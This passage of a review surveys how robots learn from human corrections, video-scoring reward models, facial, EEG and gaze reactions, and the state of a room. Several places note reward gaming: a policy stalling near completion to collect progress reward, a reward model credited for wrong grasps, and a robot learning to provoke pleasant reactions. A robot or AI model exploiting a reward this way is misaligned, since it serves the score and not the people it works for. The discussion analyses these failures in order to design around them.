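Most of these methods also treat each push as separate evidence. If someone lifts the mug over a vase and then lowers it, the robot would learn to prefer height and then to stop preferring it. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* argues that such pushes may make sense only together, and has the robot interpret them as a sequence during the task.

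### Who gets corrected, and when

Robots that learn from corrections usually treat the absence of a correction as approval. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this and other assumptions with 60 people. Each person supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put a coloured shape in the matching hole. They believed that the robot was learning from them, but it followed a script. The robot had a good version and a bad version, which would have succeeded in 75% and 25% of attempts without corrections.

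People were more likely to withhold necessary corrections from the bad robot and to give the good one corrections it didn't need. The researchers had expected the opposite, that people would trust the good robot too much and let its mistakes pass. Tiredness may partly explain the result, since the bad robot was heading for 48 failures and the good one for 16. Silence was therefore a less reliable sign of approval with the bad robot, and robots usually perform worst when they start learning.

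The study did support the idea behind the effort penalty. People who put more physical effort into a correction tended to make it more precise. But the strength of this relationship depended on how the robot moved, so a single value of $\lambda$ may not suit every robot.

### Corrections in current robot training

Large robot policies that work from camera images rarely use the push update. People instead correct them by taking over with a remote control, and designers have to choose how training uses the takeover. Bıyık notes that many methods simply penalize the robot whenever a person intervenes. This discards information about how the person fixed the problem and what they were trying to achieve.

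*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a method that trains a robot partly on the actions a person takes to correct it. People first record demonstrations and examples of success and failure. These examples are used to train a success detector, an image classifier that rewards the robot when the task looks finished. The robot then practises the real task while a person watches and takes over when it gets stuck. The person's actions are added to the training data with the original demonstrations, and a reinforcement learning algorithm learns from all of it.

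The tasks included inserting a memory module into a motherboard, assembling furniture with two arms, and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. Luo and colleagues report nearly perfect success after 1 to 2.5 hours of training for most tasks. Compared with imitation learning, success rates doubled on average and the robot worked 1.8 times as fast.

In HIL-SERL, the detector defines success, and corrections only show the robot how to reach it. If an owner keeps steering the arm around the laptop, the robot gets useful examples of delivering the mug. But the detector gives the same reward for either route, and discounting favours the quicker one, so with more practice the arm may go back to passing close to the laptop. Under the push update, the same corrections would have changed the reward.

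Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, gave corrections a larger role in pi\*0.6, a model it released in November 2025. The model takes in camera images and an instruction and produces movements. Its training combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and takeovers by expert operators:

1. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure. Every time step costs a point, and a failure costs many more.
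2. A value model learns to predict from the images how well the rest of the attempt will go.
3. The program uses these predictions to estimate each action's advantage over the robot's usual behaviour. It labels actions with a high enough advantage as good. It labels every action in a human correction as good, whatever the value model predicts.
4. The policy trains on all the data with the labels as part of its input. When the robot is working, it always gets the "good" label.

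Physical Intelligence tested the method on folding laundry, assembling cardboard boxes and making espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. These are the company's own results for the complete method, so they don't show how much the corrections contributed.

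The success labels and time penalty still define the objective in pi\*0.6, but corrections can override it in the situations where they occur. If an operator steers the mug around the laptop, the policy learns the detour as a good action even if the value model rates it low for being slow. The value model doesn't learn why the operator made the detour, so when the robot moves quickly past the laptop on its own, those actions can also be labeled "good".

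## Models that score robot video against a written instruction

HIL-SERL needs a new success detector for every task, and pi\*0.6 needs people to mark each attempt. Neither method suits a robot meant to learn hundreds of tasks, so many researchers now use a vision-language model. The model scores a video of the robot against a written instruction, such as "put the mug on the desk", and the score serves as the reward. People can change the task by typing a different instruction. Unlike the reward programs described earlier, the model needs no information about the scene beyond camera images.

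### Success, progress, change and ranking

| Output | Example | What a learner can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The mug is on the desk: yes or no | End the attempt, give a reward at the end, or keep only successful recordings to imitate |
| Progress | The task is 60% complete | Tell a near miss from an attempt that achieved nothing |
| Change in progress | The last movement helped, or undid earlier work | Credit or blame single movements |
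| Ranking | Attempt A got further than attempt B | Pick the best of several attempts, or train a reward model |

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict either success or progress from video, then used each model's output as the reward on three simulated tasks. Robots learned nearly as well from predicted progress as from the simulator's true reward, but clearly worse from predicted success. This is likely because a progress score with a small error still separates a near miss from a complete failure, while an error in a yes-or-no answer reverses the reward.

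Using a progress score as the reward at every step can teach a robot to stall just before it finishes. Suppose the task is to deliver a mug to a desk, and delivery ends the attempt. An arm that holds the mug just short of the desk, at 90% progress, receives a reward of 0.9 per step for as long as it waits. Unless future rewards are steeply discounted, it collects more by never delivering the mug. Rewarding the change in progress instead, much as potential-based shaping does, removes the incentive to wait.

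Some models predict the change directly from images taken before and after a movement. Zhang and colleagues warn that errors can accumulate when a program chains many of these predictions. If the errors are uneven, the robot can again gain reward by moving back and forth.

### Scoring with an unmodified model

The simplest option is to use a vision-language model without further training. An earlier method, GVL, gives the model a video's frames in shuffled order and has it estimate the percentage of the task completed in each. This works reasonably well with some large commercial models but badly with open ones. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) argue in *TOPReward* that the open models can interpret the video but are bad at generating numbers.

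TOPReward therefore asks for no number. The prompt contains the video so far and a statement that it shows a robot completing the instruction, and it asks whether the statement is true. Language models assign a probability to every possible next word, and TOPReward reads off the probability of "True":

$$r_t = \log p(\text{True} \mid \text{video up to time } t,\ \text{instruction})$$

Scoring longer and longer portions of the video gives a curve that should rise as the task nears completion.

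This reward requires no training, so nobody has to label video for that purpose. Chen and colleagues did use labels to choose the word, comparing candidates on successful and failed attempts and picking "True" because its probability differed most between them. The method is also sensitive to prompt format. It did worse than GVL with Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose interface imposes a chat format.

The researchers rescale each video's scores to run from 0 to 1 to draw progress curves. If a successful attempt has log probabilities of −8, −5 and −2 and a failed one has −8, −7 and −6, both become 0, 0.5 and 1. The rescaled curves are identical, so a learner that has to tell success from failure needs the raw scores.

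### Training on scored video

RoboReward is a vision-language model that Lee and colleagues trained to score finished attempts from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). Their main difficulty was that public collections of robot video consist mostly of successes. They made failures from these in two ways:

1. They kept the video and changed the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success for "place pepper in the shelf" and a failure for "clean the pot on the stove". Language models wrote the new instructions and checked the scores.
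2. They kept the instruction and cut the video off before the end.

Human judgement enters the data at three points. Operators recorded the demonstrations, which all get a 5. Evaluators in the RoboArena project scored real attempts by robot policies, including natural failures. A person also checked every example in the test set. Language models supplied or checked most of the other scores in the 45,072 training examples.

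The test set, RoboRewardBench, has 2,831 examples from 14 types of robot. Lee and colleagues ran 22 models on it and measured each one's average error against the correct score. The larger RoboReward model, with 8 billion parameters, came first with an error of 0.665 points, just ahead of GPT-5 mini at 0.691. GPT-5 had an error of 0.811. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained on robot data, came 11th with 0.906. No model did well across the whole test set, and RoboReward was off by 1.39 points on a two-armed robot that handles towels. The commercial models date from 2025, so their successors may rank differently.

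Without the manufactured failures in training, the error of the smaller RoboReward model rose from 0.845 to 1.450, but its error on the RoboArena attempts barely changed (0.806 with them and 0.797 without). Lee and colleagues conclude that the manufactured failures prepare the model for a wider range of robots and scenes. But much of the rest of the test set contains failures made by the same process, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with that process.

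### Training on comparisons of attempts

A failed attempt is hard to score. If the robot lifts the mug, drops it and lifts it again, people may disagree about how far it got at each moment, but they can easily say that a successful attempt was better. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, use this to learn from failures that have no progress labels. Their training data contains over a million recordings from 21 types of robot, as well as videos of people. The program builds three kinds of pairs from them:

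- a successful and a failed attempt at the same task
- videos of two different tasks, with an instruction that fits only one
- a demonstration and a copy in which part of the video runs backwards

The model learns to pick the better video in each pair, predict progress in the first video, and detect success. Each task has its own output, so the comparisons affect the progress score only through the parts of the network the outputs share.

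Although the method resembles learning from human preferences, no person compares the videos. The program selects the preferred one based on how it built the pair, the recorded outcome or, in some datasets, a person's score. The researchers also inspected ten recordings from each source to find when the task ended, because some operators had kept recording after finishing.

### When elapsed time stands in for progress

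Demonstrations rarely come with progress labels, so designers often use the clock. Robometer's training labels frame $t$ of a demonstration with $T$ frames as

$$p_t = t/T$$

*Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) similarly takes eleven evenly spaced frames from each recording and labels them from 0.0 to 1.0.

Suppose an operator spends six seconds lining up the gripper with the mug's handle and four seconds delivering the mug. At six seconds, a label based on time is 60%, although the mug hasn't moved. If another operator lines up the gripper in one second and delivers the mug in four, nearly the same picture gets a label of 20%. The label also keeps rising even if the operator drops the mug and picks it up again.

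To measure how much this worsens scoring, Liang and colleagues trained three versions of Robometer and tested them on recordings from places not in the training data. Frame order measures whether scores rise over the course of a successful video. Attempt order measures whether final scores rank failed, mediocre and successful attempts correctly. Both measures range from −1 to 1.

| Training | Frame order | Attempt order |
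|---|---|---|
| Time labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons, no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The score for ordering frames hardly changes, while the score for ordering attempts doubles. Ranking frames by elapsed time alone would give a perfect frame-order score in successful videos, so a high score there is weak evidence that a model can tell good attempts from bad ones.

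The same caution applies to ManiRewardBench, which Chen and colleagues built from 130 real tasks on four kinds of robot. Its progress test uses 497 successful recordings of 113 of the tasks. TOPReward, running on an open 8-billion-parameter model, scored 0.942 for frame order, compared with 0.858 for Robometer and 0.316 for GVL on the same open model.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the score depends on the instruction. On 150 successful videos, TOPReward's average log probability was −1.68 with the right instruction and −5.04 with a wrong one, or typical probabilities of about 19% and 0.6%. The score clearly depends on the instruction, but because completed tasks typically received only 19%, it is useful only for comparison and not as an estimate of the chance of success.

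In a separate test with 150 successful and 129 failed attempts, a score that combines several questions about the video ranked a random success above a random failure 93.9% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Robometer and 96.5% for TOPReward with a larger open model.

### Errors and recovery

A robot in training makes mistakes and sometimes recovers from them. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, October 2026) introduces ReSTEP, a benchmark for measuring progress in such cases. It contains 3,156 recordings of a robot either turning parcels label side up or scanning and storing medicine bottles. Annotations mark the stages of each task and the frames in which something goes wrong, such as a dropped object. The reference progress score rises through each stage, falls during an error and then rises again. A formula sets how fast the score falls, so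 it only approximates how much progress the robot lost.

Wang and colleagues point out that the usual frame-order measure penalises a model for correctly lowering its score after a mistake. They compare predictions with the reference score instead.

Their own model, REMORA, keeps a running memory of the video because two stages can look alike. It also predicts a probability for each of many progress levels. If an image could show the task at either 20% or 80% progress, averaging would give 50%, which is wrong either way. REMORA instead picks the likely level closest to its previous estimate. On the bottle task, this gave an average error of 3.3 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for taking the median.

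An existing model, SARM, trained on the same reference scores, had an error of 3.5 points on the bottles and ordered the frames slightly better than REMORA did. REMORA's lead was larger on the parcels (an error of 1.1 points against SARM's 1.8), but only one of the 196 parcel recordings in the test contained a mistake, compared with 25 of the 120 bottle recordings. REMORA's predictions were much smoother on both tasks, so its advantage in smoothness is more certain than its advantage in tracking mistakes.

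Every ReSTEP recording ends in success, so the benchmark can't test whether a model recognises an attempt that never recovers. Wang and colleagues also didn't use the scores to train a robot or test general models such as RoboReward and Robometer.

### Do accurate scores train good policies?

A model's scores can match people's judgements of recorded attempts and still train a poor policy, because a robot in training produces new videos and repeats whatever scores well. Optimising any imperfect reward carries this risk. Liang and colleagues saw it when they trained a robot arm with RoboReward, which often gave full marks when the arm picked up the wrong object. The high score ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. The arm's success rate rose from 20% to 55% with RoboReward, compared with 85% with Robometer. On a two-stage task, it stayed at 20% with RoboReward and rose to 70%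 with Robometer.

Lee and colleagues nevertheless found a strong link between accuracy and learning. In their simulations, the correlation between a reward model's accuracy on recordings and the success of the resulting policy was 0.83. They obtained most of these reward models by saving one model at different stages of its training, so the result doesn't establish that accuracy can rank models built in different ways. They then trained a real robot arm on two tasks and tested each policy 20 times:

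| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The models rank in the same order as on RoboRewardBench, though only two were compared. The yes-or-no reward from a person did best, even though predicted yes-or-no rewards had done badly in simulation. The problem in simulation was probably the prediction rather than the yes-or-no format.

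A reward model that scores higher on a benchmark can still train a worse policy, and Wu and colleagues provide the clearest example. They started with a policy that succeeded in 55.6% of simulated attempts and continued training it with different reward models. Success rose to 58.9% with their own progress model and 57.4% with Robometer, but fell to 53.4% with RoboReward and 51.1% with TOPReward, even though TOPReward had beaten Robometer on ManiRewardBench. Training with the simulator's true reward raised success to only 60.7%. They trained only one policy per reward model, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

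They also tried three outputs of their own. Progress scores worked best, ahead of success detection (57.0%) and comparing the current image with an earlier one (56.6%). Adding all three together gave 55.3%, worse than any of them alone. Speed also matters, because the robot needs scores while it practises. A progress score took about 0.4 seconds and a comparison took about 7 seconds.

A reward model can also help select the recordings a robot learns to imitate, rather than guide the robot while it practises. In their robot trials, Wu and colleagues recorded 60 attempts at each of four tasks and had a model score them. They repeated the best recordings in the training data, trimmed the middling ones to end shortly after their highest score, and discarded the rest. The robot then learned by imitating the recordings that remained. Each figure below comes from 60 test attempts.

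| Task | Before | Unmodified model | Large Reward Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put toy giraffe in bowl | 38% | 45% | 57% |
| Stack can on cube | 43% | 32% | 55% |
| Open drawer | 47% | 18% | 62% |
| Pull tissue from box | 8% | 95% | 88% |

Their trained model helped on every task. The unmodified model did better on average than no scoring, but only because of the tissue task. On the other three tasks combined, it reduced success from 43% to 32%. The trials didn't include a policy trained on recordings sorted by a person, so they don't show how much a human judge would have helped.

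Chen and colleagues used TOPReward in a similar way, giving more weight to moments in a demonstration when the score rose. This raised the total from 28.7 to 40.7 out of 60 over six tasks, with partial credit for unfinished attempts. Sorting or weighting recordings demands less of a reward model than live training, because the robot can't find new situations where the model is wrong.

Zhang and colleagues treat a reward model's accuracy on recordings and its ability to improve a policy as separate claims. An accurate score may be too slow or too noisy to learn from, and a policy may improve for reasons largely unrelated to the score, such as how the robot explores. Lee, Liang, Chen and Wu and their respective colleagues each found that their own model came first in their main comparisons. An independent team would learn more by training several policies with each reward model than by running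 another benchmark of recordings.

### What one sentence leaves out

The instruction "Put the mug on the desk" specifies where the mug should end up, but not how it should get there. An owner who worries about the mug passing over a laptop and an owner who mainly wants the coffee quickly could both type it. A model that receives only the video and the instruction gives the same video the same score for both owners, so it can't favour a detour around the laptop for one and the direct path for the other.

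RoboReward's scoring rules explicitly base the score on the final state alone, regardless of how long the robot took. An arm that swings a full mug over a laptop gets a 5 if the mug arrives as instructed. Adding "and keep it away from the laptop" to the instruction would hardly help, because the final state doesn't show the path the mug took.

Robometer and TOPReward use images from throughout the task, but mainly to assess whether the robot is completing it. Robometer's training clips all have eight frames, however long the recording was. This stops the model from treating length as a sign of quality, but it also hides how long the robot took. Video also may not show that a robot is gripping someone's arm too tightly. Zhang and colleagues add that widely spaced frames can miss an unstable grip or a brief bad contact, and they recommend combining video with force and touch measurements.

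A longer instruction can name some of these concerns, but "keep away from the laptop" doesn't specify how far, or how much extra time the owner would accept. A demonstration or a picture of the goal conveys more physical detail, though Zhang and colleagues note that models relying on them can become less reliable when the camera angle changes or the room is rearranged. People can also compare attempts on named qualities such as speed or hygiene, as in the toast experiment, but all of these methods require more from them than a sentence.

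## Facial expressions, gaze and brain signals as feedback

People react to robots even when nobody has asked them for feedback. When a robot arm swings a full mug towards someone's laptop, they may wince or stare at the laptop before pressing or typing anything. A robot that could interpret such reactions would get feedback from people who are too busy to teach it. Interpreting them takes five steps, each of which can fail.

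| Step | At the coffee desk | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sense the reaction | A camera picks up a wince | A hand covers the face, or the person hardly reacts |
| Decide whether it concerns the robot | The owner is watching the mug | The owner is wincing at an email |
| Match it to an event | The wince belongs to the swing towards the laptop | The owner reacted late, or winced in advance |
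| Turn it into a number | The wince counts as −1, or as an 80% chance of a mistake | The same expression means different things on different faces |
| Pass it to the learner | The arm swings that way less often | Noise drowns out the task's own reward, or the robot learns to provoke pleasant reactions |

The number in the fourth step can represent the reward, the advantage (how much better than usual the action was), or the probability that the person saw a mistake. Some of these steps are usually easier in experiments than in a kitchen.

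### EMPATHIC

To train a program that interprets faces, researchers need recordings of faces paired with known rewards. Cui and colleagues obtained these for EMPATHIC by giving viewers a financial stake in what they watched. Seventeen people, mostly computer science students, watched a simulated taxi drive around a small grid. Each started with $12 in poker chips and paid $4 to lease the taxi for each of three sessions. The taxi earned them $6 for every passenger it picked up, and cost them $1 when it hit a roadblock and $5 when it hit a parked car. At the end they exchanged their chips for a gift card.

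The payments were meant to align the viewers' preferences with the known reward function. The researchers told viewers only that their reactions were being recorded for research, so nobody had a reason to try to teach the taxi. The taxi switched at random between heading for passengers, roadblocks and parked cars, which kept the viewers reacting.

An existing program, OpenFace, measured the viewer's facial muscle and head movements in each video frame. A neural network used a short series of these measurements, starting when the taxi hit something, to estimate the probability of each of the three rewards. It also learned to predict gestures, such as nods and frowns, that two of the researchers had marked in the videos. The network received no information about the taxi or the map, so that it could work for other tasks.

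The program used these outputs to infer which objects the viewer wanted the taxi to hit. Three objects and three rewards give six possible rankings, which the program initially treated as equally likely. After each event, it updated their probabilities with Bayes' rule, using the network's outputs as the likelihoods.

Suppose the taxi picks up a passenger and, from the viewer's face, the network assigns probabilities of 60% to a reward of +6, 25% to −1 and 15% to −5. The combined probability of the two rankings that put passengers first then rises from a third to 60%. A second identical reaction to a passenger would raise it to 81%.

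On sessions the researchers had kept out of training, the inferred rankings were significantly better than guesses. The six researchers also tried the task, watching the faces without knowing which object was which. They averaged 0.21 on a scale where 1 is the correct order, −1 is the reverse and guessing averages 0. Only one, who scored 0.57, did clearly better than chance. The program generally did badly on the same viewers the researchers found hard to read.

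Smiles were common but were a poor indicator of whether the event was good or bad, although several earlier systems had treated every smile as praise. Hayes, Moosaei and Riek (2016), in *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes*, found something similar when 11 people taught a small humanoid robot to dance the Hokey Pokey. People smiled about twice as often when the robot got a limb's moves wrong as when it got them right (0.15 versus 0.07 times per limb). Frowns and head shakes were more useful. People shook their heads 0.21 times per limb when the moves were wrong and almost never when they were right.

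Reactions were also hard to match to events. In the taxi study, frowns and nods typically began about 1.5 seconds after the event, but reactions could start from 2.8 seconds before it to 3.6 seconds after. Button presses, which TAMER's designers expected within 0.6 seconds, are much easier to match.

Cui and colleagues also tried to train the network to predict advantage and whether each action was the best available, but neither attempt beat always predicting the average. They suspect that this is because the recordings of two neighbouring moments are nearly identical, while the correct answers can be quite different. The problem should be smaller for events worth +6 or −5, which are usually further apart. The failure shows only that this method couldn't detect advantage from the faces of 17 viewers, and facial expressions may still reflect it.

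Cui and colleagues tested the method live during the COVID-19 pandemic on ten friends in their own homes. The program updated its ranking from the viewer's face and changed the taxi's driving to match. The taxi earned more than a random policy in nine of the ten sessions. In seven, the program ended up favouring a ranking that leads to good driving, though it became confident of such a ranking in only three. The viewers' reactions were probably less informative because they had no money at stake and hadn't practised driving the taxi.

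The last test used a real robot arm that sorted cans into a recycling bin. Fourteen of the original viewers earned $2 for each can and lost $1 for anything else the arm put in the bin. The program scored each attempt by the average "positivity" of the viewer's face, because people seemed to react to whole movements rather than single moments. Ranking eight attempts by their average score across viewers matched the true order fairly well (0.70 on the same scale). The network had not been trained on reactions to this task, but it had been trained on these people's faces, and a robot at home would have only one or two faces to average.

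### Predicting key presses from faces

Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, collected far more data. Visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72, used TAMER to train an agent to play the video game Infinite Mario, and the analysis covers 498 of them. Cameras recorded their faces, but the agent learned only from their key presses.

The researchers told some trainers that their facial expressions would count as feedback too. Some trainers also saw a leaderboard that compared their player with those of friends or relatives in the same room. A neural network then took in two seconds of video around each key press and predicted whether the press was positive or negative. It was right this often on people whose faces it hadn't seen in training:

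| | No leaderboard | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Told to use keys only | 66% | 73% |
| Told that faces count too | 70% | 78% |

Random guesses were right about half the time. Trainers moved their faces more when they thought their expressions counted, and similarly when they were competing. The best result therefore comes from people who were partly performing for the camera, whereas the taxi viewers had no such instruction.

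The key presses also made two of the five steps unnecessary for the network. Each press marked when a reaction occurred and showed that it concerned the player, so the network only had to classify the reaction as good or bad. The task would have been harder if the network also had to find the relevant reactions in a whole session.

Li and colleagues trained the player on recorded sessions, replacing each press with the network's prediction. They didn't train it live from faces, partly because someone might smile for reasons unrelated to the game. In the three conditions with lower accuracy, the player did only a little better than with random feedback. In the fourth, it scored about 10 points, compared with about 20 when it learned from the true sign of every press. Both scores are low, since finishing a level gives 100 points. The recorded sessions also contained only situations that arose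 while the player was learning from real presses, so a wrong prediction couldn't lead it into new ones.

Much of the newer work tries to detect robot errors from people's reactions but doesn't yet train a robot on the result. *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Cao, 2026) describes a competition with two sets of video. One shows 45 people reacting to failures by robots and humans, and the other shows 29 people predicting how an action will turn out before it fails. The second set is useful for the timing problem because it includes reactions that precede the failure. Testing on new people remains a weak point. *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025) found that models could detect repeated errors across different interactions with the same person, but didn't test them on anyone new. *RFM-HRI* (2026) introduces a dataset of reactions to failures by a medical robot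 and notes that many studies in this area are small and specific to one setting.

### Brain responses to mistakes

When people notice a mistake, their brains produce a characteristic electrical response called an error-related potential. Electroencephalography (EEG) can record it through electrodes on the scalp. The response is involuntary, so people can give feedback without stopping what they are doing, and it doesn't depend on how expressive their faces are.

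Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used these responses as part of a robot's reward. Nobody wore electrodes while the robot learned. The researchers replayed recordings that Ehrlich and Cheng had published in 2019, in which 12 people watched a different robot do unexpected things. The method has three steps:

1. A program filters the recordings and cuts them into two-second segments, each timed to an action by the original robot and labelled as an error or not.
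2. A small neural network, the decoder, learns from 11 people's segments to estimate the probability $p$ that a segment contains an error response. The twelfth person serves as the test. Accuracy was mostly between 70% and 90%, but hardly better than chance for some people.
3. The program turns each estimate into a reward of $1 - p$, multiplies it by a weight, and combines it with the task's own reward.

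A simulated robot arm had to pick up a can and carry it past a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle and some bread. The sparse baseline gave a reward only for success and a penalty for collisions. The dense baseline added a reward for staying near an ideal path, which a person had to specify. The table shows results from the last third of training. Path efficiency compares the length of the ideal path with the length of the arm's path, and path deviation measures how far apart the two paths were.

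| Reward | Success | Path efficiency | Path deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0% | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Sparse plus EEG | 39% | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Dense | 54% | 0.74 | 0.43 |

Kim and colleagues call the EEG result comparable to the dense-reward result, which is generous given the 15-point gap, though success varied widely between runs. More importantly, it is unclear what information the EEG reward gave the arm, because the 12 people never saw the arm and their brains can't have responded to its mistakes. The paper refers to real-time decoding and time-aligned segments but doesn't explain how the program chose which recording to play after each movement.

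If the program played an error recording whenever the arm made a mistake, then a rule had already identified the mistake, and the recordings only added realistic noise. The experiment would then show that a robot can learn from a signal as unreliable as decoded EEG, but not that brain signals reveal how much clearance people want between an arm and a cereal box, which is the use Kim and colleagues have in mind.

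The right weight is also uncertain. In this study, learning went best with the largest weight tried, 0.7. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, replayed recordings from the same 12 people on a similar task with a different formula:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{env}} + \alpha\,(0.5 - p)$$

Here $r_{\text{env}}$ is the sparse reward and $\alpha$ is the weight. The formula now subtracts reward for an action that the decoder classifies as a probable mistake. The earlier formula gave no penalty for even an obvious mistake and a positive reward for every other action, which could encourage a robot to delay finishing a task that ends on success.

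The arm succeeded in 22% of attempts with the sparse reward alone, 37% with an EEG weight of 0.3, and 14% with a weight of 0.5. The largest weight gave the fewest collisions, probably because the arm became too cautious to finish the task. The researchers conclude that moderate weights reduced collisions, but their averages support this only for 0.3. Weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 all led to more collisions than using no EEG. A designer can't reuse the best weight from one task on another, and finding the best weight for each task takes repeated training with some independent measure of success.

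*An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) uses a different brain signal, changes in blood oxygen, which functional near-infrared spectroscopy measures by shining light through the scalp. The robot learns from a limited set of recordings made in advance. The signal affects the reward, the estimated value of each action and how often training revisits each recorded moment.

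### When most alarms are false

Accuracy figures for these detectors can mislead, because mistakes are often rare. Suppose 5% of moments contain a robot error, and a detector is right 80% of the time whether or not there is an error. In 1,000 moments it would produce these results:

| | Error | No error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| No alarm | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

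Only 40 of the 230 alarms are true, or about 17%. A robot that stopped at every alarm to ask whether it had made a mistake would interrupt its owner 190 times unnecessarily. If half of all moments contained an error, 80% of the same detector's alarms would be true. As the robot improves and makes fewer errors, a smaller share of the alarms will therefore be true. In the museum study, 52% of the key presses were positive, so its accuracy figures describe the easy case, where positive and negative feedback are about equally common.

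A robot can still learn from such a detector if it gets enough feedback. An alarm follows 80% of bad actions but 20% of good ones. If each alarm subtracts one point, a bad action loses 0.8 points on average and a good one loses 0.2, so the good action scores higher over many repetitions. This is probably why weak decoders could help the simulated arm in the second EEG study, which trained for 250,000 steps. A person who reacted once a second would need almost three days to give that much feedback.

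When the robot has only a few reactions to learn from, it should wait for alarms to repeat. After one alarm, the probability that the robot made an error is 17%. A second alarm for the same behaviour raises it to 46%, and a third to 77%. This calculation assumes false alarms are independent. Someone who always frowns in concentration while the robot pours coffee would set off the detector every time, and the robot would wrongly learn to stop pouring.

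### Gaze

Gaze shows what a person is attending to, but not whether they like it. An owner who keeps glancing at the laptop as the mug approaches probably cares about the laptop, but they might also be reading a message on it. In the dance study, people glanced away from the robot more often when it made mistakes (0.42 times per limb compared with 0.24), but Hayes and colleagues point out that looking away can also mean boredom or an attempt to remember something.

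Robotics researchers have often used gaze to guide a robot's vision rather than as reward. In *Look, Focus, Act* (2025), a virtual-reality headset records where an operator looks while controlling the robot's arms. The robot then processes the part of the image near the gaze point in finer detail. *Gaze on the Prize* (2025) describes an earlier method that cropped the camera image around where a person would probably look.

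Where people look also depends on the device they use to control the robot. *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* (2025) compared devices for demonstrating pick-and-place tasks and found that some of them shifted people's gaze towards checking their control of the robot. If a robot treated every long look as a sign of importance, what it learned would partly reflect how awkward the controls were.

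Work on text has used gaze more directly in reward models. *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2026) builds on GazeReward, a method by López-Cardona and colleagues that adds eye-tracking features to a reward model's text input and trains the model on ordinary comparisons. The judgement of which answer is better still comes from the comparisons. A robot could use gaze in a similar supporting role, for example to guess which feature of a movement the person was judging.

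### What implicit feedback costs

Cui and colleagues say that implicit feedback takes no extra effort from the person who gives it. In *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, Akalin and Loutfi (2021) also count this as an advantage of social signals, but they add that these signals change slowly, which affects how long a robot takes to learn. The claim that this feedback takes no effort is reasonable for a single frown but much less convincing for a whole system, because somebody has to provide the recordings used to teach the robot what a frown means.

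A detector trained on other people may work without calibration, but it will suit some users better than others. In the dance study, participants averaged about 32 visible reactions, but three showed hardly any and one showed more than 77. One participant frowned, sighed, closed their eyes and looked away, then told the robot that it had danced correctly. Cui and colleagues expect that training on an individual would improve accuracy and protect groups poorly represented in the original data. However, the individual would have to sit through labelled examples, which is a return to explicit teaching. An EEG system also requires a cap, and Kim and colleagues used recordings from one with 32 electrodes.

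Learning from reactions also depends on people watching the robot, a requirement that is easy to overlook. The taxi viewers sat alone in a room with nothing to do but watch. People at home have their own work, and a robot that learns only from their reactions can't learn while they look elsewhere.

Learning from faces also raises privacy concerns, because the robot has to keep a camera on people's faces and blurring the video would remove the expressions it needs. The datasets in Cao's competition consist of raw, non-anonymised recordings. Cui and colleagues warn that companies could use the same technique without consent to study people's reactions to advertisements or political messages and infer their beliefs about sensitive topics.

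Asking for consent can change the signal. The taxi viewers didn't know how the researchers would use their reactions, and the dance teachers thought the study was about how well people can teach a robot. But the owner of a household robot ought to know that it learns from their face. The museum visitors who had been told that their expressions would be used for learning exaggerated them, which made the expressions easier to classify but also made the feedback partly explicit. Other people may fake reactions to make the robot do what they want. Cui and colleagues give the example of a hospital robot that is learning to move through busy corridors, where one person's deliberate scowls could change how it behaves around everyone else.

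## What people's own actions and surroundings reveal

A robot can get implicit feedback from the state in which people have left a room, when they take over its controls, and when they leave it alone, without reading faces or brain signals. It is hard to work out why people acted as they did and whether they had much choice.

### What an intact vase suggests

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes Alice, who sends a household robot to a purple door but forgets to mention a vase in the way. She has been walking around the room for some time without breaking the vase. Someone who didn't care about it might well have broken it by now, so the robot can infer that she wants it intact. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) makes the same point with an elaborate house of cards, which a visitor avoids knocking over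 because somebody clearly put a lot of effort into it.

The method is called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). It treats the present state, $s_0$, as the end of a demonstration whose earlier part is missing, and adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led there:

$$P(s_0 \mid w) = \sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} P(s_{-T}) \prod_{t=-T}^{-1} \pi_w(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

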